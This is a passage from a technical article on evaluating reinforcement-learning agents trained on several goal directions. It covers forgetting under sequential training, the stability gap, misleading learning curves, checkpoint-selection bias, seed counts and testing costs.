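Ignoring the order reduces the model's improvement over guessing by about 1 per cent, while ignoring the earlier stage reduces it by about 24 per cent. For most agents, what they had trained on mattered much more than the order.

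Findings about object preferences may not carry over to directions. These agents received no command, so the test measured which object they preferred, not whether they could follow an unfamiliar instruction. The second stage also did not penalise seeking the first goal, because that goal was absent from the maze. An agent could therefore learn to seek crosses and still seek diamonds. An ant, however, cannot run east and north at full speed at the same time, so if it ignores its command, learning to run north must replace running east.

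The study suggests that an ant trained on east and then north might have achieved headings biased towards east on held-out commands, even if it runs north correctly. Training another ant in the reverse order would show whether any such bias depends on the training order. Brown and Young used one algorithm, one type of network and one training run per agent, and no agent had more than two training stages.

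Two stages may also be too few to show how forgetting develops. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer (2019) taught an image network ten tasks one by one. From the second task on, old tasks made up half of the training data. The second task interfered strongly with the first, but interference from new tasks had almost disappeared by the last few. When they trained the network only on a new task, it forgot old tasks more slowly the more often it had practised them.

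### Ways to mix the directions

The simplest remedy is to draw a direction at random at the start of each episode, as Nolle and colleagues did with parking angles. The ant then has to use the command, because the same starting position calls for different movements in different episodes. More elaborate schedules may not add much. Speckmann and Eimer compared random selection with three other schedules, two of them based on spaced repetition in human learning, on 15 grid tasks. Results varied most between runs with random selection, but the average was close to those of the other schedules.

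Even if the direction changes every episode, each update may use data from only one direction. Brown and Young's version of PPO collected 256 steps between updates, about a quarter of a full ant episode. With those settings and a single ant, about four updates in a row would use the same direction. Running several simulated ants in parallel solves this. If 16 ants each draw one of eight directions at random, an update includes about seven of the eight on average. Assigning two ants to each direction guarantees that every update includes all eight.

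Replay lets an agent train on old and new directions together when it can only collect data for one at a time. Rolnick and colleagues replayed old experience for half of the training data, which brought scores to 88 to 97 per cent of those for mixed training. Older versions of the policy had produced the stored actions, so they had to correct for the difference. Algorithms such as SAC can reuse old data more directly, but only if the buffer still holds it. If an agent trains on eight directions in turn for 500,000 steps each, a buffer that keeps the latest million steps ends up with data from only the last two. Reserving 125,000 steps for each direction would use the same memory and keep data from all eight.

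During the first block, the replay buffer contains only one command, so ordinary replay provides no variation. Hindsight relabelling can vary the command if the researcher already knows the other training directions and restricts the labels to them.

Another approach is to protect the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Nolle and colleagues tried this with PPO, using elastic weight consolidation. Without it, success on earlier parking tasks fell by an average of 90 percentage points by the end of training. The best setting reduced the fall to 76 points. This method also leaves the command constant within each block, so training still does not teach the network to use the command.

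If changing the direction every episode is impractical, for instance because a physical robot needs a new track, the researcher can train on one direction at a time in short blocks and shuffle their order. Each block should end well before the robot forgets the other directions. A pilot run can measure how long forgetting takes by retesting the other directions during a block.

### When a sequential schedule makes sense

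Some agents will have to learn in sequence once deployed. In *CoMPS*, Berseth, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that learns to tidy different homes and cannot return to every earlier one whenever it needs more practice. Rolnick and colleagues add that an agent may not control the order of its tasks or know when one ends and another begins. Results from mixed training would overestimate how well such agents will do.

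A sequential test is then appropriate, but its score combines how well an agent remembers old tasks, learns new ones and generalises. Berseth and colleagues were mainly interested in how quickly an agent learns each new task, and their method stores experience from earlier tasks to speed up that learning. After mixed training, an agent that learns slowly on that test could still follow unfamiliar commands well.

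Ordering can also help when an agent would almost never find the reward by chance. Cho, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Outcome-Directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation*, chose practice goals that moved gradually from the starting area towards the final goal. In tests on mazes, a simulated ant that had to reach a location, and robot-arm tasks, their method learned quickly, while some of the methods they compared it with never succeeded in some environments. All the comparison methods also selected or generated practice goals, so the experiment shows that the choice of curriculum matters, but not that a curriculum works better than random mixing.

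This help matters less in the ant direction task, because the ant earns some reward as soon as it moves in roughly the right direction. A researcher who still wants to begin with one easy direction can add others gradually and finish with all the training directions mixed.

### The same budget with the directions mixed

To find out whether the schedule is the cause, the researcher can train a second policy on the same directions for the same total number of steps, but sample a direction for each episode. If the sequential policy trains on eight directions for 500,000 steps each, the mixed policy trains for 4 million steps. The network, the algorithm and the size of the replay buffer stay the same. The researcher then tests both policies on the same trained and held-out directions. Several runs with different block orders would show whether the result depends on which direction came last.

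| Mixed policy, trained directions | Mixed policy, held-out directions | Likely reason for the sequential policy's poor held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The order of training |
| Good | Poor | Poor generalisation, perhaps made worse by the order |
| Poor | Poor | Too little training, too small a network, or directions that are hard to learn |

The mixed policy's performance on held-out directions counts as good only if it is better than the nearest-direction policy's. If the mixed policy does poorly even on the directions it was trained on, training a separate policy for each direction can help show why.

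Hu et al. and Nolle et al. both compared sequential with mixed training, but neither tested the policy trained on the mix on held-out directions or angles. Their results show that mixing prevents most of the forgetting. Adding a few held-out headings to the ant experiment would show whether mixing also teaches the ant to steer.

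## How periodic evaluation misleads

Researchers usually test a policy at intervals during training and plot the scores as a learning curve. The curve can mislead even when every test is correct, because a policy's score in one direction rises and falls during training. Speckmann and Eimer alternated an agent between two grid tasks, and a single test of that agent could have given almost any success rate from 10 to 80 per cent, depending on when it was run.

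### Four directions in rotation

In a hypothetical example, an ant trains on east, north, west and south, one block each, and then repeats the cycle. Its score in a direction is 1 at the end of that direction's block and halves with every later block. After the first cycle, the four scores at the end of any block are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, with a mean of 0.47.

| What the researcher tests | Result | Likely conclusion |
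|---|---|---|
| The direction just trained, after every block | 1.0 every time | The ant has mastered all four |
| The direction about to be trained, after every block | 0.125 every time | The ant has learned very little |
| All four, after every full rotation | South 1.0, west 0.5, north 0.25, east 0.125 | South is easy and east is hard |
| All four, after every block | Each direction averages 0.47 | The four are equally hard |

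In the third row, south scores best only because every test follows a south block, but the researcher concludes that south is easier. More tests on the same schedule would make this false pattern look more certain. Testing after every second block would not solve the problem, since north and south would average 0.63 and east and west 0.31. Testing after every fifth block would, because four successive tests would each follow a block in a different direction. In general, the number of blocks between tests should have no common factor greater than 1 with the number of directions.

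Scores on held-out directions can also depend on the schedule. If the ant's score on each diagonal were the average of its scores on the two neighbouring trained directions, a test at the end of a rotation would give 0.75 for south-west and 0.19 for north-east. The researcher might conclude that the policy generalises four times better to south-west than to north-east.

Real forgetting may not be as steady as this. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained language models on documents in a fixed, repeating order. On its second pass through 100 documents, a model with a billion parameters got worse at the first document until about the sixtieth, then improved. It had regained more than half of the lost performance before it saw the first document again. Shuffling the order removed this effect, and small models did not show it. The experiment did not use reinforcement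 learning, but a large policy trained in a fixed rotation might likewise score above 0.125 on the direction about to be trained. The effect can also distort comparisons between schedules. When tested on each document just before training on it, models had an average loss of 1.03 with the fixed order and 1.51 with the shuffled order, but that test covers only the next document in the sequence.

### Drops that fall between tests

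Tests run only at the end of each training block don't show how performance changes during the block. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) trained image classifiers on one task after another and tested them after every update, not just at the end of each task as was usual. They found that accuracy on earlier tasks dropped sharply when a new task began and then partly recovered, even though the network was replaying old examples. They named this temporary loss the stability gap.

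To measure it, they took the lowest accuracy on each earlier task in any test after the network had learned that task, and averaged these minimums. The table shows how this average depends on the time between tests, using the mean of five training runs.

| Images | Every update | Every 10 updates | Every 100 | Every 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 5 tasks | 73.0% | 77.4% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
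| Vehicles and animals, 5 tasks | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 100 classes of object, 20 tasks | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Four styles, from clip art to sketches | 9.6% | 11.0% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

On the digits, testing every 100 updates missed a further drop of 18 percentage points. On the vehicles and animals, accuracy fell so far that even infrequent tests measured values near zero. In two of the five runs, though, testing every 100 updates missed, by chance, a complete collapse on the fourth task.

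A larger change between tasks made the gap deeper. In one experiment, three tasks used the same digits, and each new task rotated them by a further fixed angle. Increasing that angle from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final average accuracy by 6.6 points but the average minimum accuracy by 25.1, from 94.3 to 69.2 per cent. By analogy, an ant that switches from east to west might temporarily lose more performance than one that switches from east to north-east, although rotating an image is not the same as changing a goal.

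De Lange and colleagues also found the gap with four other methods, which limit forgetting by constraining the network's updates, outputs or weights. They suggest that replay helps little at the moment of the switch because the network already fits the old examples, so replaying them produces almost no correction. Replay starts to help only after the first updates for the new task have caused errors on the old examples.

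Better replay does not remove the gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) kept all the earlier data and trained on it alongside each new task. On rotated digits, final accuracy was 97.5 per cent, but the average minimum was 86.7. However, a minimum below the final accuracy does not prove that accuracy dropped temporarily. When the network saw each new image only once, the accuracy curves for the natural-image benchmarks showed no clear gap, yet on one of them the minimum was 35.5 per cent and the final accuracy 49.8. Evaluators need the full curve to tell a temporary drop from slow improvement.

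All of these networks learned from labelled images. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) also cites evidence of the gap in large language models. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced the gap by phasing in each new task.

Evidence from reinforcement learning came later. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) tested four algorithms, including SAC, on two simple balancing problems. Each problem had three versions, introduced one at a time while the agent kept training on the earlier ones. For the first 30,000 steps of each version, the researchers tested the agent every 15 steps, with 15 episodes per test, and repeated the experiment with 50 seeds. Every algorithm's performance on an earlier version dropped sharply after at least one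 switch, then recovered partly or completely. They published only curves, so the size of the drops is hard to state.

The three versions had the same physics and rewards and differed only in how the observations were scrambled. The experiment therefore shows that the gap occurs in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how deep the gap would be when the goal direction changes.

Nolle and colleagues trained their car on one parking angle after another and tested it on all four angles every 10,000 steps with 30 episodes. These tests were frequent enough to show that SAC began forgetting midway through the third block. Testing only at the end of each block would have shown only that the forgetting began sometime during the third.

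How much a temporary drop in performance matters depends on how the robot will be used. If the ant only has to work after training ends, a drop followed by full recovery loses some training time, and the main danger is that a test happens to take place during the drop. If the ant has to work while it learns, its lowest score may matter more than its final one.

### Training return is not a test

The easiest learning curve to produce plots the rewards that the agent collects in training. On a sequential schedule, this curve covers only the current direction. In the rotation example, it would climb from 0.125 to 1.0 in every block, while the mean over all four directions was 0.47 at the end of each block. If training mixes the directions, the curve covers all of them, but it still includes no held-out direction.

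Training return can mislead even with only one goal. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on seven control tasks, including the standard ant, with 30 seeds each. They estimated the true return of every policy produced during training from 500 test episodes. Compared with these estimates, the training curves were too smooth and rose too steadily, and they showed drops late or only faintly. Training return is averaged over recent episodes, which mixes several versions of the policy, and it includes the effect of the random variation the agent adds to its actions to explore. A separate test with just five episodes followed the true return much more closely.

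The training episodes can also change. In *Where It Breaks* (2026), an agent learning to play Pac-Man cleared 84.9 per cent of its training episodes in one batch and 48.4 per cent in the next. The stored positions from which episodes restarted had changed as well, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the policy.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

Because return fluctuates during training, many researchers save checkpoints and report the best one. If they pick it by its score on the held-out directions, that score tends to overestimate the policy's performance on them, because the top checkpoint was chosen partly for a lucky test result.

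Reporting the best score from many checkpoints can inflate the result enough to hide memorisation. A policy that had memorised eight evenly spaced directions would have a true score of about 0.97. If it stayed at that level for 20 checkpoints and each test had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the 20 scores would average 1.01, and the policy would appear to steer perfectly.

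Picking a separate best checkpoint for each direction is worse. In the rotation example, every direction reaches 1.0 at some point, so this method would give a mean of 1.0, even though no single checkpoint could run in all four directions and the ant's mean at the end of a block never exceeded 0.47.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measured two effects of checkpoint selection in reinforcement learning with language models. Reporting the best checkpoint instead of the one at a fixed training budget raised scores by an average of 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark added another 0.52 points on average. The main results held, but several differences of less than a point reversed.

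Reporting the maximum score for only one of two algorithms can reverse their ranking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examines a benchmark of 26 Atari games on which an algorithm called CURL seemed to beat an older one, DER. CURL's published scores were the highest of ten tests during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it far exceeded CURL's published result, and their comparison over 100 runs strongly favoured DER.

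A researcher can still choose a checkpoint fairly by using different data for the choice and the final test. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) does this for agents that work in a computer terminal, choosing checkpoints on validation tasks and running the benchmark only on the selected ones. It chooses baseline checkpoints the same way, so a baseline that deteriorates late in training is not penalised for it. For an ant, a researcher can choose checkpoints using the validation directions described earlier.

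Choosing a policy by validation helps most when training is unstable. Echevarrieta and colleagues compared it with keeping the last policy. Excluding ties, the validated choice was better in 66 per cent of cases where the last policy's performance had dropped slightly from its best, 95 per cent where it had dropped moderately, and all cases where it had dropped badly. But the last policy was rarely very poor. On a scale from 0 for the worst policy seen in training to 1 for the best, its median score was at least 0.75 in 20 of 21 combinations of task and training stage.

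*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives another reason to report the last policy as well. In language models trained on mathematics, it was unclear whether the chosen checkpoint was any better than the final one, and testing it on the same questions used to choose it could exaggerate the gain.

### Too few seeds or episodes

Two runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different policies, and testing one policy for longer does not reduce that difference. For one direction, with S seeds and E test episodes per seed, the standard error of the mean score is

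√(a²/S + b²/(S × E))

where a is the standard deviation between training runs and b the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. Take a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. Five seeds with 20 episodes each give a standard error of 0.049, and raising the episodes to 1,000 lowers it only to 0.045. Twenty seeds with five episodes each give 0.030 from the same 100 episodes, though they need four times as much training.

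*Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) shows how a small sample can make a method look more reliable than it is. In a first screen, only one method succeeded with all three seeds. With more seeds, it succeeded in six of eight. A method with a 75 per cent success rate has a 42 per cent chance of succeeding with all three seeds.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the number of seeds affects the chance of missing a real difference or reporting a false one. Perfect steering has an advantage of roughly 3 per cent over eight memorised directions. If returns vary by 5 per cent between runs, as they nearly did for Jeong and colleagues' ant, a standard calculation shows that a researcher needs about 45 runs of each algorithm for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that advantage. Comparing each run with its own nearest-direction baseline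 should take fewer runs, because differences in running speed largely cancel out.

Agarwal and colleagues found that published experiments typically use 3 to 10 training runs, and they recommend reporting a confidence interval made by repeatedly resampling the runs. Their intervals for an average over 26 games were reliable with about 10 runs per game, while those for a single game needed at least 20 to 30. Averaging over many directions improves reliability less than averaging over games, because each game had its own separately trained agents, whereas all the directions in a run share one policy. The results for 72 headings from one run are therefore not independent, and the resampling should draw whole runs, keeping each run's directions together.

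Testing on too few episodes also makes the worst moment in training look worse than it was, because noise makes the lowest of many scores too low, as it makes the highest too high. On the digits, De Lange and colleagues measured the largest drop within any 100 updates as 21.2 points with 1,000 test images per task and 27.8 points with 100. For the ant, Echevarrieta and colleagues found that five episodes per checkpoint ranked the policies much as 500 did, with a rank correlation of 0.92, and that 25 episodes raised the correlation to 0.98.

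### A testing procedure and what it costs

A fair test uses separate directions for training, validation and the final test. With 24 headings spaced 15 degrees apart, the ant can train on 0, 45, 90, ..., validate on 15, 60, 105, ..., and be tested on 30, 75, 120, .... Every validation and test heading is then 15 degrees from the nearest trained one. If the test covers a wide untrained arc, the validation directions need a separate arc of similar width, because the checkpoint that performs best near trained headings may not perform best far from them.

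During training, the researcher saves a checkpoint at a random step in each 100,000-step interval, because saving exactly every 100,000 steps would sample the same five points in every 500,000-step block. A sequential schedule also needs a few extra checkpoints soon after each switch to catch temporary drops in performance. The researcher then tests every checkpoint in all 24 directions, from the same starting positions and without exploration noise, but doesn't look at the test scores until after choosing a checkpoint using the validation scores.

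The chosen policy and the last policy both get a longer final test on new episodes. The report gives their scores on trained and held-out directions separately for every seed, with an interval across seeds. On a sequential schedule, the order of the blocks should vary between seeds so that no direction always comes last.

The table shows the cost for one run of 4 million training steps with 40 checkpoints.

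| Tests | Simulator steps | Share of training steps |
|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints, 5 full episodes per direction | 4.8 million | 120% |
| All checkpoints, 5 episodes of 200 steps per direction | 0.96 million | 24% |
| Final test of two policies, 25 full episodes per direction | 1.2 million | 30% |

Running full episodes at every checkpoint would take more steps than training. Short episodes take fewer steps, but they miss late falls and give more weight to the first strides. Test steps need no learning updates, and a second machine can run them while training continues, so the added time may be smaller than these shares suggest. Testing an ant as often as Pusch and colleagues tested their policies would be impractical, because 15 full episodes in a single direction would take 15,000 steps for every 15 steps of training.

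Screening checkpoints before testing them fully can save more trials. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) screened 181 checkpoints of a robot policy and tested only six finalists on all four of its tasks. This took 7,980 trials in total, whereas testing every checkpoint 100 times on each task would have taken 72,400. All the checkpoints came from one training run, so the published intervals do not cover variation between seeds. For the ant, screening should use a few episodes in every validation direction, because screening on one direction would favour checkpoints saved just after the ant had practised near that direction.

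Testing 40 checkpoints in 24 directions, with five episodes each, would take 4,800 trials on a physical robot. Cutting the number of checkpoints is better than cutting the number of directions. The fair option that needs the fewest trials is to mix the training directions, fix the length of training in advance and test only the last policy. This gives no learning curve, but it needs no validation directions, and the researcher can use the time saved to run more seeds.
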